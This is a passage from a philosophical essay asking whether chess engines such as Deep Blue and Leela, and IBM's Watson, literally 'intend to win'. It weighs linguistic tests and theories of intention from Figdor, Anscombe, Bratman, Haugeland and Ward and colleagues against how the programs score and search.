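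Figdor also reports that VerbNet, a related database, puts "intend" in the same classes as "try" and "wish". This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the classification began by grouping verbs by the sentence patterns they allow, and two verbs can share a pattern even if one requires much more of its subject than the other.

Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, accepts that the scientists may be wrong and that only humans have psychological properties. To argue that some of the sentences are true, Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, turns to mathematical models. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed from experiments in which people chose between two answers. In a simplified form, each step of a decision works like this:

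new total = old total + drift + random noise

The total starts at 0. Suppose a person answers "same" when it reaches +10 and "different" when it reaches −10. Without noise, a drift of 2 per step would take 5 steps to reach an answer, and a drift of 0.5 would take 20. Harder questions have a weaker drift, so they take longer and noise is more likely to push the total to the wrong answer. The person can be more accurate by moving the limits further out, but she will be slower.

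Neuroscientists applied the model to fruit flies that had to choose between two concentrations of an odour. When the concentrations were closer together, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer than normal flies to reach similar accuracy. Figdor points out that although scientists choose to try a model on flies, they cannot choose whether it fits. She concludes that we have objective evidence, though not proof, that flies do what people do when making a decision.

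### Her case against metaphor and technical senses

In 1962 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that a cell in the visual system preferred a slit of a particular width and orientation. In a reply included in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015), Figdor asks who ever took this for a metaphor. She calls metaphor one of the weakest alternatives to her view, and thinks people resort to it because they have already assumed that the sentence can't be literal. According to García Rodríguez's *Cognition beyond the human domain* (2020), Figdor also argues in her book that the usual tests for metaphor either give no clear result or presuppose that the words have a specifically human core, which is the point in dispute.

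A better alternative is that scientists have given the words a new technical sense, just as "cookie" came to mean a small piece of code from a website. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post suggested that a neuron's "preference" is likewise just its tuning, meaning that it fires more for some stimuli than others. He thought that if anyone objected to the word, neuroscientists would drop it and point to a graph.

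Figdor replies that writers usually mark such a large change of meaning, at least at first, for example with scare quotes. She also asks what the change would be. If "decides" refers to a mental process in people and to mere behaviour in flies, we need a reason for treating them differently when the same model fits both. If the fly has only a weaker version of deciding, we need a reason for taking the human version as the full one. Figdor compares this assumption to calling a mantis shrimp's vision inferior because it differs from ours. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests a possibility she omits, that the fly's capacity is similar to ours but neither the same nor a lesser version.

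Figdor's remark about scare quotes creates a problem for applying her argument to machines. Fossa finds that writers on artificial agents make extensive use of inverted commas, capitals and coinages such as "e-trust". Samuel's quotation marks and Ferrucci's "sort of" are similar hedges. By Figdor's standard, such hedges are some evidence that these speakers did not mean the words in quite the usual way.

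### Traffic is not a liquid

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that a model can fit two things without showing that they are of the same kind. Engineers use equations for liquid flow to predict traffic flow without concluding that traffic is a liquid. Similarly, when psychologists built the drift-diffusion model, they already assumed that people make decisions, rather than discovering it from the model.

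Other models of decision-making describe someone who identifies the problem, recalls the options and applies a rule to choose between them. Drayson notes that nobody has successfully applied these models to flies, and counts this as evidence against saying that flies decide. Figdor distrusts such models because they take humans as the standard, but Drayson answers that the drift-diffusion model began with humans too.

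García Rodríguez makes a related complaint. The scientists who studied the flies assumed that flies make decisions and asked how a mutation affected the process, so their success cannot settle whether flies decide at all. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), a commentary by the philosopher Edouard Machery, instead explains most of these uses as extensions of senses that the words already had, which may be about behaviour only. People said that ivy prefers shade long before anyone modelled a plant's decisions. They may also have already had a sense of "want", limited to behaviour, that they could apply to chess programs.

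García Rodríguez also proposes that psychological categories may have no core features. A cucumber, unlike an apple, is not a typical fruit, but it is just as much a fruit. Intending might likewise involve a range of features, such as flexible behaviour, feeling and connections with beliefs, none of which is essential. A chess program could then intend to win, though not in a typical way. *Reply to Figdor* (García Rodríguez 2020) reports that Figdor finds this compatible with her own view. But it is hard to say how many features are enough, and if one is enough, thermostats may also have intentions.

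### From fruit flies to chess programs

Figdor's evidence comes from living things. In 2014 she said her view could in principle extend to artificial cases, and she later wrote that advances in artificial intelligence might soon remove the restriction to biology. When a reader mentioned memristors, a type of electronic component, she replied that she would consider non-living cases in future work.

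Her argument about verbs applies fairly well to "intend." Unlike "pirouette," whose meaning includes being a dancer, "intend" does not seem to include being alive in its meaning. So "the program intends to win" may be literal, though even then it may be false.

The argument from models applies less well to chess programs, because people build them. A programmer could write a few lines that add drift and noise until a total reaches a limit. The program would fit the drift-diffusion model perfectly because it would be the model, and few people would take the fit as evidence that it makes decisions. Nobody could arrange for flies to fit the model. A program that learned from its own games and turned out to match a model of human choice would be better evidence, provided that its makers had not aimed for the match. Even then, the model describes a choice between two options, which may take a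 second or two, while an intention to win has to last for the whole game.

Figdor also limits her claim to what scientists write for other scientists, and excludes popular science. A grandmaster's notes on an engine game do not report experimental results, so her reasons for reading journal articles literally do not apply to Sadler's remark about Leela.

### Duplicates and imitations

Fossa writes about artificial agents directly, and thinks we can hardly avoid describing them in words for living things. Designers set out to make a machine do, without supervision, what only organisms did before, so the likeness is there because they put it there. We can understand the shared words in two ways. If we treat the machine as a duplicate, the same concepts apply to it and to the original, and Fossa calls this homology. If we treat it as an imitation, the differences matter as much as the similarities,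 and Fossa calls this analogy. (Biologists use "homology" for likeness due to common ancestry, which a chess program and a grandmaster obviously don't have.)

If we say by homology that Deep Blue intended to win, we mean that it intended to win just as Kasparov did, and we might expect it to have been pleased with the result. If we say it by analogy, we mean that it chose moves that led towards winning, as he did, but we should add that it knew nothing of the prize money. Fossa recommends analogy and warns that people slip from one use to the other without noticing, because the word "intends" is written the same way in both.

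Saying that programs "intend" things can also change what we mean when we say it of people. Someone who gets used to saying that a program intends to win because it plays the move with the highest score may start to think that Kasparov's intention was nothing more than this. Fossa fears that our words for human life will become poorer as a result. Figdor is more hopeful, because she thinks we may learn that features we considered essential to a capacity are only features of the human version. Neither of them says what is essential to intending, which we would need to know to decide between them.

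### Tests with sentences

Linguists have ways of testing whether a word has the same meaning in two uses. One is to make a single word serve both subjects. "John and his driver's license expired last Thursday", an example that Figdor borrows from a linguistics textbook, sounds like a joke because "expired" has to mean "died" for John and "became invalid" for the licence. The effect is known as zeugma. Now try the same thing with two chess players:

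> Kasparov and Deep Blue both intended to win.

This doesn't sound like a pun, so "intended" probably doesn't have two meanings as far apart as those of "expired". According to *How to think about Zeugmatic oddness*, philosophers often use the oddness of such puns to argue that a word is ambiguous and refers to more than one kind of thing. Without that oddness, the argument doesn't apply to "intended".

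However, the test does not show that the sentence is true. Someone who thinks that Deep Blue intended nothing will also hear no pun, and will just say that the sentence is false of Deep Blue. The test does not rule out pretence either, since a child can say that she and her doll are both tired. Nor does it prove that "intended" has only one sense. Collins (2023) discusses the sentence "Lunch was delicious, but lasted all afternoon", which sounds fine although "lunch" means the food in the first half and the occasion in the second. Related senses are also very common, and Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, notes that most nouns, verbs and adjectives are often thought to have more than one.

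Comparisons are a stricter test of whether a word keeps the same meaning when applied to a computer. "Watson wanted to win as badly as Ken Jennings did" sounds strange, perhaps because "wanted" means something different for Watson, or perhaps only because we don't know how to measure how badly Watson wanted anything.

Another test is to assert the sentence and then deny it:

> The program intends to win, but it doesn't really intend anything.
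>
> Kasparov intends to win, but he doesn't really intend anything.

The sentence about Kasparov sounds contradictory, but a sensible person might well say the one about the program. If she does, she was claiming less about the program than she would have about Kasparov. The test doesn't show why, because she could say the same sort of thing after using a metaphor, a pretence or a technical term ("but it isn't really a cookie"). She may also have used "intends" in its ordinary sense and then remembered a theory that machines have no minds, in which case her denial reflects the theory rather than the meaning of the word.

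People also deny such sentences in a more ordinary way. Someone who says "It doesn't intend to win, it's playing for a draw" accepts that the program has an aim and corrects a mistake about which one. Two players could settle that disagreement by seeing whether the program repeats moves when it could safely play on. This test would not settle the philosopher's denial that the program intends anything, because she can accept everything the players observe.

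Linguists also use "deliberately" to test whether a sentence presents its subject as a doer. "The ice deliberately melted" is odd, but "Deep Blue deliberately gave up the pawn" sounds fine, and it means that the machine had not overlooked the capture. Yet people also say that the printer deliberately jammed, usually as a joke, so the word can be acceptable even when nobody thinks the subject is a doer. The test also applies to descriptions of moves, not to "intends" itself. "Kasparov deliberately intended to win" sounds wrong even though he certainly intended to, because people don't normally form intentions on purpose.

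"In order to" requires even less. A smoke alarm beeps in order to wake people, but the purpose is its designer's. If a designer's general purpose is enough, "Deep Blue gave up the pawn in order to open a line" could be literally true even if Deep Blue has no purpose of its own. Replacing "in order to" with "because it wanted to" removes this possibility. "The alarm beeped because it wanted to wake people" sounds fanciful, whereas "Deep Blue gave up the pawn because it wanted to open a line" sounds like ordinary chess commentary. English speakers seem to talk about the program more as they would about a player than about an alarm, though they could be doing so in pretence as easily as in earnest.

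## What intending requires beyond pursuing a goal

A thermostat pursues a goal, but people who say that a chess engine intends to win usually mean more than that it pursues a goal as a thermostat does. Most philosophers of action agree that intending requires something more, but they disagree about what. Anscombe emphasised the reasons people can give for what they are doing, and Bratman emphasised commitment. John Haugeland, who wrote about artificial intelligence, thought that a player has to care about the game. A chess engine comes closer to meeting some of these conditions than others.

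### Giving a reason

Anscombe argued that to call an action intentional is to say that we can ask the agent "Why did you do that?" and expect a reason. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social". Anscombe denied that an intentional action has, when it occurs, some extra inner feature that a slip of the hand lacks. If she is right, failing to find a part of a chess engine that is its intention does not show that the engine differs from us.

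The player who took a pawn with her knight might say that she did it to open the king's file, that she wanted the file open for her rook, and that she wanted the rook there to win. Each answer gives an intention behind the step before it. Anscombe thought that such a series describes an order in what the player is doing, whether or not she went through it in her mind before moving. But if the player accepts that taking the pawn won't open the file, she can't go on saying that she took it for that purpose.

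Engines can produce something similar. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes settings that make Leela print the sequences of moves it expects, along with figures for every move it considered. A user might read that the knight takes the pawn, Black retakes, and the rook comes to the open file. If a longer search then finds that Black can keep the file closed, the capture's score falls and the engine may choose another move. To this extent, it gives up the capture for the same reason the player would.

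But the user cannot learn from the printed line which of these consequences the engine made the move for. The capture may also shut in the engine's own bishop, which is as much a consequence of the move as the open file. A person can say that she wanted the file and merely put up with the trapped bishop. With an engine, the user has to work out the answer to "Why?" herself by trying altered positions and comparing the scores, as the two annotators did with the knight sacrifice.

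### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe also held that someone who does a thing intentionally knows, without having to watch herself, that she is doing it. A chess player doesn't find out that she is castling by looking at her hands. This knowledge need not be a conscious thought.

Anscombe explained how this differs from ordinary knowledge by comparing a shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following the shopper. If butter is on the list but not in the basket, the mistake is in the shopping when the list is the shopper's, and in the list when it is the detective's.

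We can apply the comparison to a chess engine whose moves a human operator makes on a real board. The engine prints a rook move to e1, but the operator absent-mindedly puts the rook on d1. When she notices, she corrects the board, not the printout, so she treats the printed move as she would a shopping list. The engine also did not need input from the board to identify the move it had selected. So far, its output resembles a person's statement of what she is doing.

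Now suppose nobody notices. The engine receives the position with the rook on d1 and starts searching from there. It may throw away stored analysis that no longer fits, but it cannot treat d1 as a mistake in carrying out its move. A human player would protest that she had meant to go to e1.

Requiring an agent to be able to say what it is doing would be too strict, since Anscombe thought that animals have intentions. *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) quotes her remark that a cat's movements in stalking a bird hardly express its intention, any more than a car's stalling expresses its being about to stop. Yet the cat intends to catch the bird. We can describe it as crouching, or more fully as stalking, and what it sees guides its movements.

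Marcus, in *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, argues that a cat stalking a bird knows what it is doing. It slinks when it could scramble, and stays out of the bird's sight, because it is stalking. Marcus contrasts the cat with the right ventricle of the heart, which pumps blood into an artery in order to get it to the lungs. The ventricle has a function and can fail to perform it, but nobody thinks it intends anything, because it does not do one thing in light of knowing that it is doing another.

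An engine seems to fall between the ventricle and the cat. It responds to detailed information about the board, and it may choose a capture because of the rook move that will follow. But being in the middle of an attack is seldom its reason for making a move. A fresh copy of the engine, given the same position but no record of the game, would usually play the same move, whereas two cats in the same patch of grass may be up to quite different things. Leela's network also takes in the seven previous positions, so its choice can depend a little on how the current position arose.

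Marcus also thinks that a cat's aims exist only in what it is doing, while a person can decide to catch a mouse tomorrow without doing anything about it today. An engine in the middle of a game might have the cat's kind of intention to win, since it is already playing. But a player who decides at breakfast to win that evening's game has an intention that neither the cat nor the engine could have.

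### Commitment

Bratman's argument for commitment begins with the limits of human thought. People often have no time to deliberate when they must act, or can't trust their judgement then. They also take on projects that last for months and involve other people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, they cope better if they can settle some questions in advance and leave them settled. Intentions therefore resist reconsideration, though not absolutely. They also shape further planning, because someone who intends an end has to find means to it and avoid plans that conflict with it.

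A player who decides on a kingside attack will look for ways to bring up her rook and will decline to exchange it. She won't ask herself at every move whether to attack on the other side instead, unless something has changed.

Her intentions should also be consistent with one another and with what she believes. Suppose her knight attacks a queen and a rook at once. She knows she can't take both, so on Bratman's account she does not intend both captures, even though she is trying for each. An engine's search tree will contain both captures, each following a different reply by Black. This is not inconsistent, because the lines in the tree are possibilities the engine has examined, and it has not committed itself to any of them.

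Many engines choose each move from scratch. Even if the last move prepared an attack, the engine compares all the options again on the next turn and will drop the attack for a move that scores a hundredth of a pawn higher. It may still play a long, coherent attack, because good moves in similar positions tend to resemble one another.

"Afresh" needs some qualification, because engines often keep the results of earlier work. The notes to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) refer to "reused nodes", which are positions that Leela has already searched. Leela divides its search into visits, each of which usually adds one position to the tree, and it normally plays the move with the most visits. Suppose that it expected Black to castle and has already spent 6,000 visits on a rook attack in reply and 1,000 on a king move. Black does castle, and Leela has time for 4,000 more visits:

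```
Rook attack ..... 6,000 already
King move ....... 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 at most
```

By default, Leela stops searching when no other move can catch up, so it plays the rook attack at once. This looks like resistance to reconsideration and serves the purpose Bratman gives, saving time for thinking, but it depends on Black making the expected move. If Black pushes a pawn instead, Leela starts from whatever visits it gave to positions after that push, and the attack has no special status among them. A person who had settled on the attack would first ask whether it still worked. Leela carries over something closer to a memory of its calculations than to a decision.

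A move that is ahead in the search stays ahead only because of its figures. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used tablebases to check Leela's moves in endgames with three or four pieces. In one position, Leela first ranked a king move that only draws above the winning moves, then switched to a winning move after about 12,000 simulations (the paper's term for visits).

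### Leela's dawdling

Even if an engine has no lasting plans, its aim of winning never changes during the game. Leela's play in endgames that it was already winning gives some reason to doubt that this constant aim is enough commitment for intention.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), the developers explained one odd habit. Their program could look up results in a tablebase, but only for positions straight after a capture or a pawn move. With seven pieces left, it might have two choices:

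```
Keep the extra piece ........................ 99% chance of winning
Give it up for a "won" six-piece ending .... 100% chance of winning
```

"Leela happily goes there", the chess engine's developers wrote of the six-piece ending, but it then had to find the winning moves without the tablebase, and it sometimes drew or even lost. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains that some tables store only the result of a position, while others store what an engine needs to finish the game. Leela was using only the first kind. By Bratman's account, a person who intends to win should ask how she will do it before she gives up a piece to reach a theoretical win. Leela chose the position with the higher score without a plan for winning from there.

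Users also complained that Leela was slow to finish won games. One wrote in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* that in winning endgames it gave pieces away for nothing, and finished the game only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was close. This rule lets a player claim a draw if each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The user added that Leela seemed to be torturing the loser.

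Other users thought nothing was wrong. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), a forum thread started by user 123, one participant replied that the results were good and the games were just ugly. Another pointed out that Leela gives up pieces when it calculates that this won't affect the result, and that an engine's rating depends on results, not material.

Leela's network predicted only the result of the game. A quick win and a slow win both scored close to +1, the value of a certain win, so tiny differences between the predictions could decide the move. In 2020 the developers added a "moves-left head", which predicts how much longer the game will last. They said it might make the search take shorter routes to a win, "hopefully reducing 'shuffling'", but they had only begun to train networks with it.

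In the settings listed in *Engine parameters*, a shorter win earns a bonus of at most 0.03, and only when the score is already above 0.80. Here is an invented case in which one move earns the full bonus:

```
                               before    with bonus
Shuffle the rook (40 left) ..... 0.97       0.97
Push the pawn (12 left) ........ 0.96       0.99
```

Leela used to shuffle the rook here, and now it pushes the pawn. A user in *The new MLH settings* says it "goes for the kill" with the new settings.

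The dawdling shows that an engine can prefer winning at every move and still make no progress toward a win. Someone who has been meaning to write a book review can put it off for months in the same way, since on any given day she can still write it later. We would begin to doubt that she intended to write it.

Leela stopped delaying its wins, however, because a preference for shorter games was added to how it scores moves. It otherwise chooses moves as before, and nobody gave it a plan that it sticks to. Even if the delays were evidence that Leela lacked commitment, the change doesn't show that it gained any. Behaviour in won endgames is therefore a poor guide to whether an engine meets Bratman's condition, and the way it searches is a better one.

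Statistics on how accurately an engine plays may not help either. Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play. Leela's stronger network made 46 mistakes in about 1.58 million queen-against-rook positions, with 400 simulations per move. But because they tested each position separately, an engine could make no mistakes by this measure and still never win. They left for later research how often Leela keeps a win but moves further from checkmate, and how often it would run into the fifty-move rule.

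### Choice with commitment

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's idea into formal logic, in an article called *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*. They began by defining a persistent goal. In plain words, an agent has a persistent goal of bringing about p if:

1. it believes that p is not true now;
2. it has the goal that p will be true later;
3. it will not drop this goal until it believes that p has come true or that it never will.

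An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action right after believing it was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out doing the action by accident.

If we count a chess engine's scores as beliefs and goals, it meets these conditions quite easily with respect to winning. The game isn't over, and the engine ranks winning above everything else and will do so until the game ends. It meets the third condition only because it cannot drop the goal, which may not be what we normally call commitment. Yet the third condition implies that a human player who offers a draw because she is tired, while still believing that she could win, never had a persistent goal of winning.

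Cohen and Levesque allowed for cases like hers with a weaker kind of persistence, in which an agent may also drop a goal when its reason for the goal disappears. She might have intended to win so long as she had the energy. This makes the definition more realistic, but also easier for an engine to meet. We could say that any engine that picks the highest-scoring option is committed to attacking the king so long as the attack has the highest score.

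The third condition also bears on a tournament game that Warren Smith recalled in the forum thread, in which Leela gave up its queen. He assumed that the position was a draw with best play both before and after, so in theory this was not a mistake. But against a fallible human, it would have ended any hope of winning. If we treat a score of 0.00 as Leela's belief that it will never win, Cohen and Levesque's definition allows it to drop the goal. But a person who intended to win would probably have kept the queen and waited for the opponent to make a mistake.

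The three conditions set no deadline for p, so an agent could meet them while always putting p off. Cohen and Levesque therefore had to assume separately that no agent puts off its goals forever. For Leela, the fifty-move rule limits such delay.

### Caring about the game

In a 1979 article, *Understanding Natural Language*, Haugeland wrote: "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He developed this thought in later essays, often using chess as an example. A piece of wood is a bishop, and an arrangement of pieces is checkmate, only because of the rules. So to treat something as checkmate, a player must be able to recognise when someone has broken the rules, and must refuse to accept it. If a bishop ends up on a square it could not have reached, she has to find out what happened and correct it, or admit that this is no longer chess. Haugeland thought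 that she can insist on the rules only if she is committed to the game, so that something is at stake for her when it breaks down.

Chess engines obey the rules more reliably than people do, because they choose from a list of legal moves. They can also reject bad input. The 2020 Leela release that introduced the moves-left head also added more checks for errors in incoming commands. But Haugeland's condition is about what a player would defend, and Leela will play for whatever result its user chooses. One setting gives the value of a draw for White. At 0 the scoring is standard, and at −1 a draw is as bad for White as a loss. A user who changes this number changes what Leela is playing for, and Leela does not object. In tie-break games known as Armageddon, people also play with a draw counted as a loss for White, but they have to agree to that rule first.

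Cheats are a problem for Haugeland. A player who moves her rook while her opponent is looking away doesn't care about the rules, yet she surely intends to win. Haugeland could reply that she intends only to be taken for the winner, and relies on other people to care about the rules. This may hold for winning, since a win exists only under rules, but it can't hold for intention in general, because Anscombe's cat intends to catch the bird and there are no rules for catching birds.

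If "giving a damn" means more broadly that things matter to the agent, the cat meets the condition and the engine still doesn't. The user who discussed Leela's new settings wrote that it "doesn't care which move to pick" when every move wins, meaning that the scores were nearly equal. In Haugeland's sense, Leela doesn't care when the scores are far apart, either. But the broad condition needs its own argument. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, and would ask why a program that can't be disappointed can't intend. Haugeland's answer depends on the rules of the game, so it better explains why an engine might not intend to win than why it might not intend anything at all.

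### If the win were certain anyway

To say what a machine intended, computer scientists often want a condition they can test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one based on what the agent would do if things were different. In its simplest form, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some alternative action would have been just as good for the agent, had the alternative also been certain to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

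Suppose that an engine is choosing between a knight sacrifice and a quiet move, and that their scores are its chances of winning:

```
                          sacrifice    quiet move
As things are ............. 0.9           0.6
If the win were certain ... 1.0           1.0
```

As things are, the engine prefers the sacrifice, but if it were certain to win either way, it would have no reason to give up the knight. By this definition, it therefore sacrificed the knight intending to win.

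The same method tells us about the other effects of the sacrifice. Suppose that it opens the king's file, draws the king out and shuts in the engine's own bishop. We give each of these effects to the quiet move and see whether it catches up with the sacrifice, which scores 0.90:

```
Quiet move, as it is ........................ 0.60
  if it also shut in the bishop ............. 0.50
  if it also opened the file ................ 0.75
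  if it also drew out the king .............. 0.75
  if it opened the file and drew out the king  0.90
```

Shutting in the bishop makes the quiet move worse, so the engine did not intend to shut it in. Under McCarthy's axiom, this would have been intended because the engine foresaw it. The quiet move becomes as good as the sacrifice only with both the open file and the exposed king. Ward and colleagues allow for joint reasons like these. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, but she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

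This reverses the earlier test for annotators, which removed the open file to see whether the engine would still sacrifice the knight. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose that either the open file or the exposed king alone would be enough to raise a move to 0.90. The engine would then still sacrifice the knight if we removed just one of them, so the earlier test would imply that it made the sacrifice for neither reason. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intended both, which seems more sensible.

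Their full definition also takes account of luck, and its answer depends on which alternative moves we include. Suppose the opponent has 100 equally likely ways to play. The sacrifice wins in 90 of them, and the quiet move wins in 60 of those 90. To make the quiet move as good, we only have to add wins in the other 30. If the quiet move is the alternative, the engine intentionally causes a win only in those 30 cases, because it would have won the other 60 anyway. If the alternative is a blunder that always loses, the engine intentionally causes the win in all 90.

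Ward and colleagues' definition builds on an earlier one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which required an intended outcome to be one of the best the agent could get. Ward and colleagues give the counterexample of an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence, so on the earlier definition it intends the user to watch only in that case. Ward and colleagues prove that on their definition, an agent intentionally causes only outcomes it believes it can affect.

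They also offer a version that works without knowing the agent's scores, which is to fix an outcome and watch whether the agent's behaviour changes. Other researchers had trained a program on a video game called CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach the end and got the coin every time. With the coin placed right in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

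But a thermostat passes this test too, because it switches off the heating if the room is going to stay warm anyway. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they think it becomes more appropriate as a system behaves more like a rational agent. Their definition distinguishes a goal-seeking system's aims from the side effects of its actions, but unlike Bratman's and Haugeland's conditions, it requires nothing beyond pursuing a goal.

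The definition also isn't meant to cover intentions for the future. In many of Leela's endgames, every sensible move wins, so by this definition Leela does not choose one of them over another in order to win. The same is true of a person with five winning captures to choose from. She still intends to win, and to explain how, we need something like Bratman's lasting commitment.

### Intention by degrees

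All these definitions give a yes or a no. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measuring intention by degrees, to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. The "intention quotient" compares how likely the system made an outcome with the most and the least likely that it could have made it:

intention quotient = (actual chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance)

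The system's "agency" is the difference between the highest and lowest chances it could give the outcome. If this difference is close to zero, the system could hardly affect the outcome, and we can infer little from its behaviour about what it intended.

Suppose the best possible play from some position wins 90% of the time and the worst wins 10%. An engine that wins 80% of the time has a quotient of (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.88. If someone sets it to lose and it plays as badly as possible, the quotient is 0. But a beginner who tries as hard as she can and wins 30% of the time scores only 0.25. The quotient measures skill as well as aim, so a low figure is poor evidence that a weak player did not intend to win.

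In the table below, the tablebase is a program that plays by lookup alone.

| Condition | Searching engine | Tablebase | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can say why it made the move, and knows what it is doing without watching itself (Anscombe) | Partly: it can print the line it expects, but not which effect it wanted | No: it can report only stored results | Usually |
| Has a commitment that resists reconsideration and shapes later plans (Bratman) | Hardly: it may keep old calculations, but not decisions | No: it looks up each position separately | Yes, though she may change her mind |
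| Keeps the goal until it is achieved or seems impossible (Cohen and Levesque) | For winning, yes, if a fixed scoring rule counts as a goal; for plans along the way, mostly no | For winning, yes, on the same assumption; it has no other plans | Often, but she may agree to a draw because she is tired |
| Cares about the game and its rules (Haugeland) | No | No | Usually, unless she cheats |
| Would have no reason for the move if another were certain to bring the same result (Ward and colleagues) | Yes, when the move improves its chances | Yes, if it compares results; no, if it stores only one move for each position | Yes, when she makes the move in order to win |

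## What inside chess programs and Watson could answer to "intends to win"

When we say that a player gave up a knight because she intended to win, we credit her with an aim and usually with some plan for reaching it. If the same sentence is true of a machine because of what is inside it, we should be able to identify which part serves as the aim and which serves as the plan. The aim would be the part we would have to change to make the machine work toward a different result. A plan would be a record of later moves that affects the move the machine makes now.

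### Scores and expected lines in Deep Blue and Stockfish

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute the machine's victory over Kasparov to several things, including a search chip, extensive parallel computing and a complex evaluation function. Slides from Hot Chips, a conference on computer processors, describe the machine as 30 computers with 16 chess chips each, which together examined an average of 200 million positions a second. Each of the 480 chips had its own copy of the evaluation function, so the machine's preferences were not in any one place.

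An evaluation function by itself is not an aim, just as a wine guide's scores are not a desire for wine. Deep Blue's scores affected its play only because the search compared them and the machine then played the move with the best result. If Deep Blue had an aim, it consisted of the scores together with the rule for using them.

The designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and added others to deal with computers' known weaknesses. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 testing and developing the machine's chess knowledge. In such a program, it can be easier to find a part that corresponds to "it wants the centre" than one that corresponds to "it intends to win". Suppose the program adds 0.20 to its score for a pawn in the centre. If a programmer removes this bonus, the program will give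 up the centre more readily.

A chess program's score for checkmate, the obvious candidate for an aim of winning, affects its choice of move only when the search reaches a checkmate, which rarely happens at move twenty. Otherwise the program plays for extra pieces, a safe king and so on. Its makers gave bonuses for these things because they believed that such advantages lead to wins, but the program doesn't contain that belief.

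Stockfish also combines a search with an evaluation function. Its 2016 version had separate hand-written terms for features such as king safety and threats. Current versions score positions with a neural network, so nobody can identify the term for the centre any more, but the rule of playing the move with the best score is still easy to find.

The best candidate for a plan in either program is the line of play that the search expects if both sides choose their best moves. In the small search tree shown at the start, that line is White's rook move followed by Black opposing the rook. The expected line affects the present move, since White's rook move gets its score from the position at the end of the line. But half the moves in any such line are the opponent's, which the program can only predict, and it treats its own later moves in much the same way, as the moves that will probably score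 best when the time comes. The expected line is therefore closer to a forecast that includes the program's own moves than to the commitment that Bratman requires.

### What a draw is worth

Like Leela, many chess programs let the programmer or user change the score of a draw. The usual name for this setting is the contempt factor, and Stockfish had one for some years. Suppose that a program stands slightly worse and could repeat the position to get a draw:

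```
                        draw scored 0.00    draw scored -0.30
Repeat the position ......... 0.00               -0.30
Play on .................... -0.20               -0.20
```

With the first setting the program takes the draw, and with the second it plays on. A spectator might say that it was content with a draw in one game and was trying to win the other. This difference corresponds to a single number in the program.

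It is harder to say what that number stands for. Chess Programming Wiki's *Contempt Factor* explains that it reflects how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent, so that the program avoids draws against weak opponents and prefers them against strong ones. A person who turns down a draw for this reason believes her opponent will make a mistake and wants to win. The program has only the −0.30, which we could count as a low opinion of the opponent or as a dislike of draws, and both readings predict the same moves.

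The wiki also describes a program that overvalued draws. At a computer championship in Lyon in 1990, Échec was close to winning against Mephisto but repeated the position, because it gave the draw a score of about four pawns. It presumably scored checkmate far higher than that, but it scored its advantage on the board lower than the draw. So a program isn't necessarily playing to win just because its code gives checkmate the highest score. That also depends on how it scores a draw compared with positions in which it is merely doing well.

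### Watson's strategy component

In Watson, the strategy component was separate from the part that answered the questions. It chose the next clue, decided whether to buzz, and set the bets on Daily Doubles (hidden clues that only the player who finds them may answer) and on the last clue, Final Jeopardy. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that the strategy component ran on a single server with only a few processor cores, while about 3,000 cores searched for answers.

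The strategy component included a neural network that estimated Watson's chance of winning from the three scores and what was left to play. The team trained it on millions of simulated games against models of human contestants. To value a bet on a Daily Double, Watson combined two of these estimates:

value of a bet = p × W(score + bet) + (1 − p) × W(score − bet)

Here W is the estimated chance of winning with a given score, and p is the chance of answering correctly, which Watson estimated from its results on earlier clues in the same category. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its two opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so p was 75%, and the best bet by this formula was about $9,300. The best bet would have been $5, the smallest allowed, if p were 45%, and the whole $11,000 if p were 85%.

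This is a better candidate for the aim of winning than anything in a classical chess program at move twenty. Watson chose its bets by estimating how each would affect its chance of winning and comparing the results, not by trying to collect dollars that its makers thought would help it win.

Watson actually bet $6,700 in that game, because the team had programmed it to limit its risk. The smaller bet lowered its chance of winning from 76.6% to 76.4%, but would have left that chance more than ten percentage points higher after a wrong answer. Ferrucci (2011) explained in *Smartest Machine* that Watson had once bet huge amounts on Daily Doubles, because this won most often over many games. He disliked the risk in any one game and had the strategy changed, so his preference became part of what Watson was maximising.

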